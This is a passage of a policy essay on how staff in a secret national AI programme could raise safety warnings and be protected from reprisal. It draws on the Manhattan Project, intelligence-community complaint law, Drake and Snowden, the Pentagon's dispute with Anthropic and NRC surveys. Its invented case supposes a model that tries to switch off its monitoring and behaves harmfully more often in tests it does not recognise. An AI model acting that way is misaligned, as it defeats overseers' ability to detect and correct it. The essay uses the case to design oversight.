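| 15 March, 2 p.m. | The model tries to switch off the monitoring | Any technical employee can halt the run |
| 15 March, 3 p.m. | The halt reaches one hour | The senior manager on call |
| 15 March, 8 p.m. | The board and a senior official receive the report | The board extends the pause |
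| From 16 March | The developers work on another safety case | The board, by four votes |

The director can delay the training run at any time but cannot start it alone. A colleague who thinks no government should train such a model cannot stop the run, because he is not reporting an imminent danger.

Requiring four votes makes the board less likely to approve a dangerous run but more likely to block a safe one. Suppose each member independently has a 30% chance of misjudging a safety case. With a simple majority, the board would approve a dangerous run 16% of the time and block a safe one equally often. With four votes required, it would approve a dangerous run only 3% of the time but block a safe one 47% of the time. The higher threshold is reasonable here because a blocked team can come back with better evidence, whereas a dangerous run may be impossible to undo.

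These figures depend on the members deciding independently. If two of the five vote no and the president can replace them before the next meeting, the developers may get the four votes they need without improving the safety case.

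## Carrying a secret warning outside the chain of command

If the president replaces the board members who vote no, an engineer who still thinks the run is dangerous has to look for help outside the programme. In a secret programme, she can't simply describe the problem to someone she trusts.

*Compartmentalisation*, limiting what each person knows to what their task requires, also reduces the number of people who could notice the problem. Suppose that 100 of the programme's 2,000 staff know the test results and 100 know how to tell when the model has detected a test. If managers assign the two kinds of access independently, about five people will have both and can see that the 0.5% figure is misleading. If recognising the danger also requires a third fact that 100 people know, there is a 78% chance that nobody in the programme knows all three.

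Staff who see the danger can lawfully tell very few people. Their best hope is a *cleared recipient*, someone outside the chain of command who can lawfully receive a secret warning. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had almost no such recipients.

### A fear that physicists could check

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air and spread the fire around the world. Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, later said it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

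The project's leaders had physicists work out the answer. Hans Bethe led the theorists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, he recalled that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose work "put the question really at rest".

Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, so the fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Three of the project's scientists concluded in a 1946 report that the losses would always be larger, though at the temperature where the margin was smallest they were only about 1.6 times the gains. Reaching such temperatures would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far bigger than any the project was considering. Even then, the transfer of energy from electrons to light, an effect Compton himself had discovered, would have widened the margin.

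The three scientists finished their report a year after the first bombs exploded, and they still wanted more work on the question. The project's physicists had therefore relied on earlier calculations that nobody outside the secret project could check. The public eventually heard the conclusion when Time reported Bethe's testimony to a Senate committee that bombs were extremely unlikely to ignite the air or the sea.

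### A petition that stopped on the way to the president

By the spring of 1945, the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb, and some of its scientists worried about how the government would use it. In June a committee led by the physicist James Franck argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust in the United States and start an arms race. The Franck Report proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place.

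Franck took the report to Washington and left it for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. A few days later, a panel of four scientists, including Compton, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The government had therefore considered the demonstration Franck proposed, whether or not the panel had read his report.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote to President Truman. According to Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, Szilard's draft of 3 July called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman to rule out using them in that phase of the war. Szilard's final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is milder and asks Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States has published detailed surrender terms and Japan has refused them. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed this version,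 dated 17 July.

Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it on 24 July to Kenneth Nichols, an army officer. Nichols passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, on 25 July, the same day the army issued the order to use the bomb. Groves kept the petition until August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August. The Nuclear Museum states that Groves and the military did all they could to keep the petition from Truman.

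Groves was also looking for ways to act against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's science adviser, asking for information about Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, had already left. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and in late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one. By his later account, security officers confronted him with a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he showed that much of it was false. The project let him leave on the condition that he not tell his colleagues why, so they did not hear the argument that had persuaded him. He told them he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland, which was also true.

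### Why the two warnings fared differently

Teller and Szilard worked on the same secret wartime project, and Compton heard from both. Teller's warning was technical and Szilard's was moral, but the warnings also differed in other ways, so these two cases alone don't show that secret programmes listen to technical warnings and suppress moral ones.

Teller raised his question three years before the first test, when answering it took a few physicists some time and delayed nothing. His colleagues could calculate the answer, and it was reassuring. Nobody knows what Groves would have done if the calculation had come out the other way. Szilard finished his petition the day after the test, less than three weeks before the attack. He asked for a decision that only the president could make, and he had to send his request through officers who wanted the opposite.

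The Franck Report helps to separate these explanations. It made much the same kind of argument as the petition but arrived five weeks earlier, and the government considered and rejected its main proposal. Timing therefore seems to have mattered as well as subject. Had Truman received Szilard's petition, he might still have rejected it, as he was entitled to do. The clearest failure is that Groves, whose plans the petition opposed, could decide whether the president received it.

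Compartmentalisation was also looser at Los Alamos, where Teller asked his question. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, insisted that its scientists discuss the whole problem together, although Groves would have preferred to keep them apart. Oppenheimer was less open about policy. Teller later said he had declined to circulate Szilard's petition there because Oppenheimer advised against it.

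### The "urgent concern" route

Staff at American intelligence agencies can now complain through a legal route that the people whose conduct is in question are not supposed to control. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* sets out where a complaint goes and forbids reprisal against an employee for making it, unless she knew it was false or deliberately ignored whether it was true.

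An employee or contractor who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" first takes it to the intelligence community's inspector general. The main kind of urgent concern is a national security matter involving a serious problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, excluding differences of opinion about public policy. Lying to Congress about an intelligence activity and punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern also count.

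The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it, with any comments, to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may still contact the committees. But she must first ask the director, through the inspector general, how to do so securely, and then follow the director's instructions. The law sets no deadline for those instructions, and courts cannot review anything the director or the inspector general does in this process.

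The director also supervises the inspector general and can forbid an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must give the committees the reasons within seven days. Agencies can't refuse the inspector general access to material just because it is compartmented.

Very few complaints reach Congress. The inspector general's office received seven between October 2025 and March 2026, and none had gone to Congress, according to IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The office judged that three were not urgent and that two came from people who had no right to use the route. Another complainant withdrew, and one case was still open. The complaints may all have been weak, but in one rejected case more evidence arrived after the 14 days had passed.

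A complainant who had reported a defence contractor could not use the route because their employer was not part of the intelligence community. The same restriction could exclude most staff in an AI programme run by the Energy Department's laboratories.

### A complaint that got through

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained to the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Atkinson found the complaint urgent and credible on 26 August. Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, should have forwarded it to Congress by 2 September. He instead consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers said that the complaint was not an urgent concern and that he did not have to send it.

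Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and they demanded to see it. They received it on 25 September, 44 days after the officer filed it. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

The complaint reached Congress late, and it got there largely because Atkinson was willing to tell members that he disagreed with the director. In 2022 Congress changed the law so that, within the executive branch, only the inspector general decides whether a complaint is an urgent concern.

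ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) disputes Atkinson's finding, arguing that he relied on second-hand information and two biased witnesses. But he only had to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and the White House's own record of the phone call supported the complaint's central claim. Engineers will also need to report what they learn from colleagues, because compartmentalisation keeps them from seeing most of the evidence themselves.

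### A complaint that waited for instructions

The 2025 complaint concerned the conduct of the director herself, Tulsi Gabbard. According to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026), the complaint alleged that somebody had restricted the circulation of a highly secret report for political purposes. It also alleged that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department.

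The complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026), a legal charity, say their client sent the inspector general a single page in April, leaving out the most secret facts because the client did not know who would read it. They say the client completed the complaint on 21 May, after investigators asked for the evidence. In between, Gabbard placed in the inspector general's office an adviser who reported to her. Her spokeswoman said the office had been politicised.

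On 4 June Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. Two days later the complainant asked for instructions on contacting the committees. On 9 June Johnson received new evidence and found that the first allegation did not appear credible. The law required her office to notify the complainant within three days, but Whistleblower Aid says it learned of this finding only in February 2026.

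Johnson's office asked Gabbard's office for the instructions at least once a month. Christopher Fox became inspector general in October and kept asking. Gabbard told him in December that she had not known about the request. She gave final approval for Congress to see the complaint on 30 January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*.

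In early February the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in each chamber and the heads of the intelligence committees, could finally read a redacted copy, which they had to hand back. The complainant still had no instructions on 24 February, according to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. The director's office had refused to show the eight members the full underlying report, citing executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential.

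| Step | Legal limit | 2019 complaint | 2025 complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general assesses it | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Director forwards a credible complaint | 7 days | 30 days | Not required, since the inspector general had not found it credible |
| Director explains how to contact the committees | None | Not needed | Still missing after more than eight months |
| Members of Congress first read it | 21 days if credible | 44 days after filing | More than eight months after filing |

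*Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) reported that Gabbard's office denied holding up the complaint. Her lawyers could point to the complaint's unusual secrecy. Fox wrote that the underlying report was the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern, and only one earlier complaint had needed hand delivery to Congress. PBS News' *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard* reported that he also said he would not have judged the complaint urgent.

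The case is therefore poor evidence that officials buried a well-founded warning. It does show a problem with the procedure, because eight months is too long to wait for instructions even if the complaint was wrong. Everyone involved could claim to be following a law that let the subject of a complaint decide when the complainant could speak to Congress.

Jay Clayton became director in August 2026 and also leads the Super Intelligence Force. He would therefore issue the instructions for a complaint about an intelligence agency's AI programme while leading the government's effort to stay ahead in AI. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that in September he rejected calls to pause AI development. He may handle such a complaint fairly, but an engineer who wants a training run delayed has reason to wonder whether he will.

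Officials can also withhold intelligence from the lawmakers who might receive such a warning. *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026) reports that lawmakers briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from Gabbard's office in June 2025 and again in January 2026, after her team accused them of leaking.

### Drake and Snowden

People who think the internal routes are inadequate often cite Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA). After 2001 he complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and congressional staff that the agency was wasting money on a surveillance system called Trailblazer and had rejected a cheaper one that protected Americans' privacy better. The Pentagon's auditors largely agreed about the waste, but the NSA kept working on Trailblazer until 2006.

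Drake then spoke to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten crimes, five of them under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the following year, and he admitted only a minor computer offence. His supporters think this proves that the official routes don't work. Defenders of the system can reply that investigators did take up his complaint, and that employees can't assume they may go to the press whenever their agency disagrees with them. Both views can be right, because the auditors could report on Trailblazer but not stop it.

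The evidence about Edward Snowden is more disputed. He was a contractor who gave journalists a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013. He says he had raised concerns with more than ten officials, but the NSA says it found only one relevant email, a question about legal authority. In 2016 the House intelligence committee reported that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with privacy and that he had done great damage to national security. Snowden and his supporters reject that account.

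One of the programmes Snowden revealed collected the telephone records of millions of Americans. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had not authorised it. But a secret court had approved the programme and the intelligence committees knew about it, so an official complaint would have gone to people who had already accepted it. A channel designed to reveal hidden wrongdoing is much less useful when the people who receive the complaints support the practice, though this does not justify everything Snowden took. PEN America's *Nowhere to Turn* criticises the intelligence agencies' internal channels more broadly, calling them weak.

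An AI programme might have the same problem if the committees had already endorsed its schedule, so at least one recipient of a warning should have had no part in approving the work.

### What a leak could give away

The case for secrecy is stronger in AI than in many other fields, because a thief can copy the finished product. A trained model is a set of numbers, called *weights*, that fits in a file. Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, argues that a rival who stole the weights could skip years of work and discard the model's safeguards. The theft would also shorten the American lead, leaving less time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wants equal protection for the main training methods, which an engineer could explain in a short conversation. He recommends strictly separating information and constantly monitoring the staff who know it.

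Insiders also pose a threat. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors have yet to prove the charge. According to Asianet Newsable, Clayton cited the case as a sign of how far people will go, but did not say a foreign state was behind it.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes five security levels that researchers at RAND, a think tank, devised for protecting models. The highest is meant to withstand spy agencies with a thousand or more people working on the theft. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, says its extreme measures need to apply only to small groups who work directly on the most advanced models, because most staff don't need to read the models' weights.

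Someone receiving a safety warning needs to know what the model did, how often, how sure the testers are and what the programme plans to do next. She doesn't usually need the model's weights. She may need the test methods to check the claim. These require protection, because a description of how a model evades monitoring could help someone else evade it.

Each extra recipient still adds some risk. If a programme with 2,000 cleared staff adds 15 outside recipients, the number of people who could leak something rises by less than 1%. But if only 20 people know a particular finding, telling all 15 raises the number who could leak it by 75%. This is a good reason to begin with a short warning and give the details only to recipients who need them.

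Staff who have no one they can lawfully warn may also be more likely to leak. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA required two people to approve sensitive tasks and watched its employees more closely. Those measures make theft harder, but they don't give worried employees anyone to talk to.

### A list of cleared recipients

A national AI programme could name the people cleared to receive warnings before anyone has one to give. The list below draws on the failures of 1945 and 2025, and no government has tried what it proposes. This route is for disagreements that a panel can't settle or that the programme's leaders ignore. An alert about a model escaping would still use the faster CRITIC-style route.

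| Recipient | What they may see | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| The programme's inspector general, with two AI specialists | Everything except the weights | Confirm receipt the same day and assess the warning within five days |
| The safety board | Test results and methods | Vote again on any run the warning affects |
| Four named members of Congress from both parties, with one technical adviser each | The warning, then the evidence in a secure room | Demand a written answer from the director within seven days |
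| A testing team in another agency | The model, under supervision, and the disputed tests | Repeat the most important tests and send the results to the other official recipients |
| A named official in the president's office | Any objection, including one to the programme's purpose | Give it to the president within three days and confirm this in writing |
| A cleared lawyer | The employee's draft | Advise her in confidence about what she may tell whom |

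The inspector general has specialists because the credibility test is hard to apply without them. Johnson could not decide within 14 days whether an allegation about her own field was credible. A lawyer with no AI training would find it harder to judge whether a model had detected that it was being tested.

Every employee should receive the security instructions on her first day, so she never has to ask the director's permission to use them. The instructions would tell her which secure room or computer system to use for each recipient. If a warning were too sensitive for the usual system, the inspector general would have two days to arrange hand delivery.

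The form would have two parts. The first would be a page without the most secret details, like the one the complainant wrote in April 2025, and would go to the inspector general, the safety board and the members of Congress at once. The second would contain the evidence, which only recipients who needed it for their job would open. If a recipient missed a deadline, the system would send the warning to the next person on the list, so nobody could stop it by doing nothing, as Groves did.

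The programme's director should not be able to remove anyone from the list of recipients. Suspending a recipient's security clearance would have the same effect, so only an official outside the programme should be able to do it, and Congress should hear the reason within a day.

Even under a law containing all this, a president could claim executive privilege over the evidence, as the director's office did in 2026, and Congress might have to fight the claim in court for months. Elections also change who receives a warning. Jim Himes, who criticised the delay over the Gabbard complaint, will take over the House intelligence committee in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026). Naming recipients from both parties makes the route depend less on which party is in power.

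The programme should also publish a short, unclassified summary whenever a panel or the board upholds a serious safety finding. The panel would write it, and a security officer could remove a passage only by explaining in writing what harm it would do. The inspector general would settle disagreements within 30 days. The summary would give the finding, its uncertainty and the programme's response, and leave out anything that would help someone copy the model or defeat its safeguards. Other laboratories could then check their own models for the same fault. In his statement to the Senate, Bethe similarly assured the public that the air would not catch fire, and did so without revealing how to build a bomb.

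### The invented case

Suppose the president has replaced two board members who voted no. On Friday 12 March 2027, the new board approves the training run with the monitoring unchanged, even though the panel has found that the failure rate is closer to 5% than 0.5%. The run starts on Monday.

Under the existing intelligence route, the engineer would have trouble even if she had filed on 1 March. The inspector general could take until 15 March to assess her complaint and the director until 22 March to forward it, so the committees might hear of it a week after the run had started. If the inspector general could not decide whether the complaint was credible, the engineer would have to wait for instructions, which have no deadline. The director could also argue that she merely disagreed with a policy. Her complaint would be stronger if the programme had knowingly given Congress the 0.5% figure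 as the true failure rate, since a false statement to Congress is an urgent concern in itself.

With the list, she sends the one-page warning on 1 March and objects inside the programme at the same time. The inspector general's specialists finish assessing the warning by 6 March. The members of Congress learn of the panel's finding on 10 March and ask the director for an answer by 17 March, two days after the planned start. They cannot stop the run themselves, but they can telephone the director over the weekend, hold a closed hearing and threaten to cut the programme's funding. If the director goes ahead, she knows that people outside her control have seen both figures.

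The testing team in the other agency probably can't repeat the tests in time, but its results would still matter for the decision to give the trained model access to other systems.

The colleague who knows that a manager approved invalid tests takes his evidence to the inspector general, who can compare it with the signed records. Another colleague, who thinks no government should train such a model, writes to the president. The official in the president's office has to deliver the letter within three days and can't keep it in a drawer, as Groves did, though the president can still reject it.

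A public summary might read: "In tests that the model probably did not recognise, it behaved harmfully about ten times as often as in all tests combined. Reviewers are uncertain about the exact rate." It would then state whether the programme had delayed the run. A rival would learn that the model can recognise tests, but not how the testers worked out which tests it recognised. People at AI companies already discuss the problem of models recognising tests in public.

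## Preventing reprisal and measuring the fear of it

After an engineer's warning reaches Congress, she still works for the director it embarrassed. Officials in a state programme can harm her in ways a private employer can't, and her colleagues will watch what happens to her before they decide whether to report the next fault.

### Taking away a clearance

A scientist on secret work who loses her security clearance can't read her own test results or enter her own office. Officials can suspend the clearance before proving anything against her.

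The best-known case is Robert Oppenheimer's. After the war he chaired the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and in October 1949 they recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work anyway. In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945, signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's old links with communists, but the letter also listed his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The AEC agreed, four to one, on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract ran out.

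The AEC had some real grounds for acting against Oppenheimer. He admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend who had sounded him out on passing information to the Soviet Union. But the AEC had known most of the facts when it cleared him in 1947. Investigators who search anyone's past for long enough will probably find a real fault, so finding one doesn't explain why they started looking.

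In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She did so because the commission had broken its own rules.

An employee today would also struggle to get a retaliatory clearance decision corrected quickly. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board cannot review the substance of a decision to deny a security clearance. Agencies may not use clearances for reprisal, but review of alleged reprisals stays mostly inside the executive branch.

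A national AI programme would need to keep the power to suspend a dissenter, since she might really be a spy. It could suspend her access at once but keep paying her, and tell the inspector general the same day. Her access would return automatically unless an official outside the programme confirmed the suspension within 14 days.

### Dismissal by a contractor

Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer, managed research for a subcontractor at the Hanford site in Washington State. The Energy Department is building a plant there to turn radioactive waste from weapons production into glass. He doubted that the plant's mixing equipment would keep solids from settling in the tanks, where they could trap hydrogen or collect plutonium. In July 2010, shortly after he handed over a list of about 50 unresolved problems, his employer took him off the project and moved him to a basement office with little to do.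 The company laid him off in 2013.

The company denied punishing him and settled his lawsuit in 2015 for $4.1 million without admitting fault. The Energy Department had stopped work on a large part of the plant in 2012 because of technical problems, including with mixing.

Tamosaitis had complained to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reported in 2011 that the plant had a "failed safety culture". The Energy Department then reviewed other sites, and three senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine whether contractors' staff could raise concerns safely. GAO responded with *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016).

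The auditors read 87 complaint files from ten sites from fiscal years 2009 to 2014, or fewer than two complaints per site per year. They chose the sites with the largest budgets among those where someone had complained, so the files do not represent the whole department.

Over the previous 20 years, the Energy Department had issued two violation notices to contractors for unlawful retaliation. In 2013 it decided that it lacked the authority to enforce part of its ban on retaliation over nuclear safety, although it had enforced it before. GAO also learned of a subcontractor that lost its contract after reporting safety concerns, and of an employee who lost her job, allegedly because she had cooperated with the auditors.

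Some people's complaints failed because of the complaints procedure. The department dismissed one complaint because it was too vague. The employee supplied more detail on appeal, and the department rejected the appeal because it considered the detail a new version of events. A lawyer might have prevented this, but a worker who has just lost her salary may not be able to afford one. The contractor already has lawyers, and the department can reimburse the contractor's defence costs.

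A contractor that expects two penalties in 20 years has little financial reason to restrain its managers. An AI programme could write the penalty into each contract. For example, it could deduct a fixed share of the fee and refuse to pay the contractor's legal costs whenever an investigator upholds a reprisal complaint. Such a penalty might have made Tamosaitis's employer more hesitant to move him, though it would not have given him his job back.

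### The dissent letters of 2025

In the summer of 2025, employees of several federal agencies published letters objecting to the Trump administration's policies, and the agencies reacted very differently.

At the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, 92 people signed by name in June and about 250 more signed anonymously. The director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that respectful dissent was productive, and the agency did not suspend the signatories as a group that summer. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), more than 170 people signed by name and about 100 anonymously. The EPA put 139 of them on leave within days and began to dismiss some in late August. It said it would not tolerate career officials who undermined the administration's agenda.

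NASA's staff published their letter in July, objecting among other things to weakening the technical authority the agency had created after the Columbia accident. In August, employees of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) warned that cuts and inexperienced leadership could lead to another failure like the one after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. About 180 people signed, 36 of them by name, and FEMA put about 30 people on leave the next day.

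The EPA letter was mostly an objection to policy, which elected leaders are entitled to reject, but they can do so without suspending anyone. The FEMA letter was much closer to safety dissent because it predicted a specific kind of disaster. Both agencies punished people who had spoken publicly, so these cases are weaker evidence of how they treat a quiet report to a manager, though their staff may fear punishment for either.

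The share of anonymous signatures is an unreliable measure of fear. It was about 37% at the EPA and about 80% at FEMA, where staff signed after the EPA had punished its own employees. But it was already 73% at the National Institutes of Health in June, before any suspensions. The agencies, organisers and wording all differed, so comparing the shares can't isolate the effect of the EPA's punishments.

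### Pressure on a whole supplier

A government that buys AI from a company can punish the company instead of an employee. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is therefore not safety dissent in the strict sense. But Anthropic based its objections partly on its own tests of its model, Claude. The government's treatment of Anthropic affects how welcome such results will be elsewhere.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a technical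 reason for the limit on lethal autonomous warfare: Claude was not yet reliable enough for it. His objection to surveillance was partly about policy, since he thought existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but gave Anthropic three days to drop the restrictions. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without them. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the formal designation, dated 3 March, was the first of an American company.

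Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and because its leaders had questioned a use of Claude while operations were under way. The questioning was a remark that one unnamed executive made to another software company, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Careful employees will stop asking questions if a question can count as evidence of a security threat.

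Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could get into a model already running on military systems. She pointed out that, the day after the designation, Michael had told Amodei they were "very close" to an agreement. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

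The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, decided differently under the second law. In April it declined to pause the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so in the majority's view the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the Pentagon needed done. The court also rejected the free-speech claim, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest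 and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Michael says Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the military phone the company for permission when it needed an exception. No commander wants to do that during an operation, so the Pentagon has a good reason to buy from someone else. The courts disagree about whether the government could go further.

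On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the September ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

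Managers at other AI companies now have a commercial reason to discourage findings that might lead them to refuse a government request. Michael is also to build the system through which AI companies alert the government to breaches and jailbreaks. A company may hesitate to report bad news to someone who has treated a supplier's criticism as a security risk.

A government could reduce this problem by agreeing in its contracts to do no more than end the contract if a supplier reports a safety limit. The supplier's staff would also need their own route to an inspector general, because a company under this kind of pressure may not pass their warnings on.

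### Proving reprisal

Managers who punish an employee for speaking up seldom say so, so American whistleblower laws commonly divide the proof into two steps. In the version GAO describes for Energy Department contractors, the employee must first show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the action taken against her. If she does, the contractor needs "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have treated her the same way had she said nothing.

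A contributing factor need not be the main reason. A civil servant can usually show that her disclosure was a contributing factor by proving that the manager knew about it and acted soon afterwards. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the employee does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The case concerned a financial whistleblower law with the same two steps.

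In the invented case, the engineer objected in March. Suppose that in May 2027 the programme moves her to a team that writes manuals. The director knew about her objection, so the timing supports her claim of reprisal. The director replies that the testing team was due to shrink anyway, and a judge thinks this is 60% likely to be true. If the director only had to show that this explanation was more likely than not, the engineer would lose. The "clear and convincing" standard has no official number, but lawyers often put it at around 75%, so the engineer wins under that standard.

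Judges also compare how the employer treated similar people who had not given a warning. A compartmentalised programme makes that comparison difficult, because the engineer may not be allowed to know who else moved or why. If she filed her objection anonymously through a surrogate, she also has to show that the director guessed who was behind it. The inspector general should therefore keep a sealed record of who filed each dissent and who learned the name, and have access to everyone's personnel files.

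The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how weak evidence of reprisal can look without such a rule. In 2010 its inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower performance ratings in the period right after they filed a non-concurrence, but he could not establish that the filing had caused the lower ratings. Under the two-step test, that timing might have been enough to require the managers to justify the ratings.

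### What complaint numbers leave out

The Office of Special Counsel usually receives between 1,000 and 2,000 disclosures of wrongdoing a year from federal employees, and counts complaints of reprisal separately. A rise in either number is hard to interpret.

Suppose managers at an agency punish 200 people in one year and 10% of them complain, resulting in 20 complaints. The agency then appoints a trusted investigator. The next year managers punish 100 people and 40% of them complain, so complaints double to 40 even though reprisal has halved. If staff lost faith in the investigator instead, reprisal could double while complaints fell.

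When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied reprisal in its own offices, it asked its lawyers, personnel officials, inspector general and staff union for their records. The records suggested about five reports of reprisal in three years, according to *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018). Yet in a 2015 survey, 20% of employees said they had heard in the past year of someone getting a negative reaction after raising a differing view. In an agency of well over 3,000 people, that is more than 600. They may all have heard about the same few cases, or most of the people affected may never have reported it.

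### Two readings of the NRC's survey

The NRC's study is in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), which answered a request from Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists. The study draws on the inspector general's 2015 survey, which most of the staff answered.

| Statement or question in the 2015 survey | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 77% |
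| I can raise any concern without fear of retaliation | 68% |
| Staff can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 64% |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 49% |
| Willing to use the formal dissent procedures | About 62% |
| Unwilling to use them | About 15% |

Of the staff who were unwilling to use the procedures, 82% (about 12% of all staff) gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. Roughly a third of employees thought the procedures harmed people's careers, and about half didn't know.

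Both measures had improved over the longer term. In 1998 only 45% thought it was safe to speak up, and in 2002 only 37% thought staff could tell their superiors the truth. But neither measure had changed significantly since 2009, and the share who believed management was trying to prevent retaliation had fallen from 57% in 2012.

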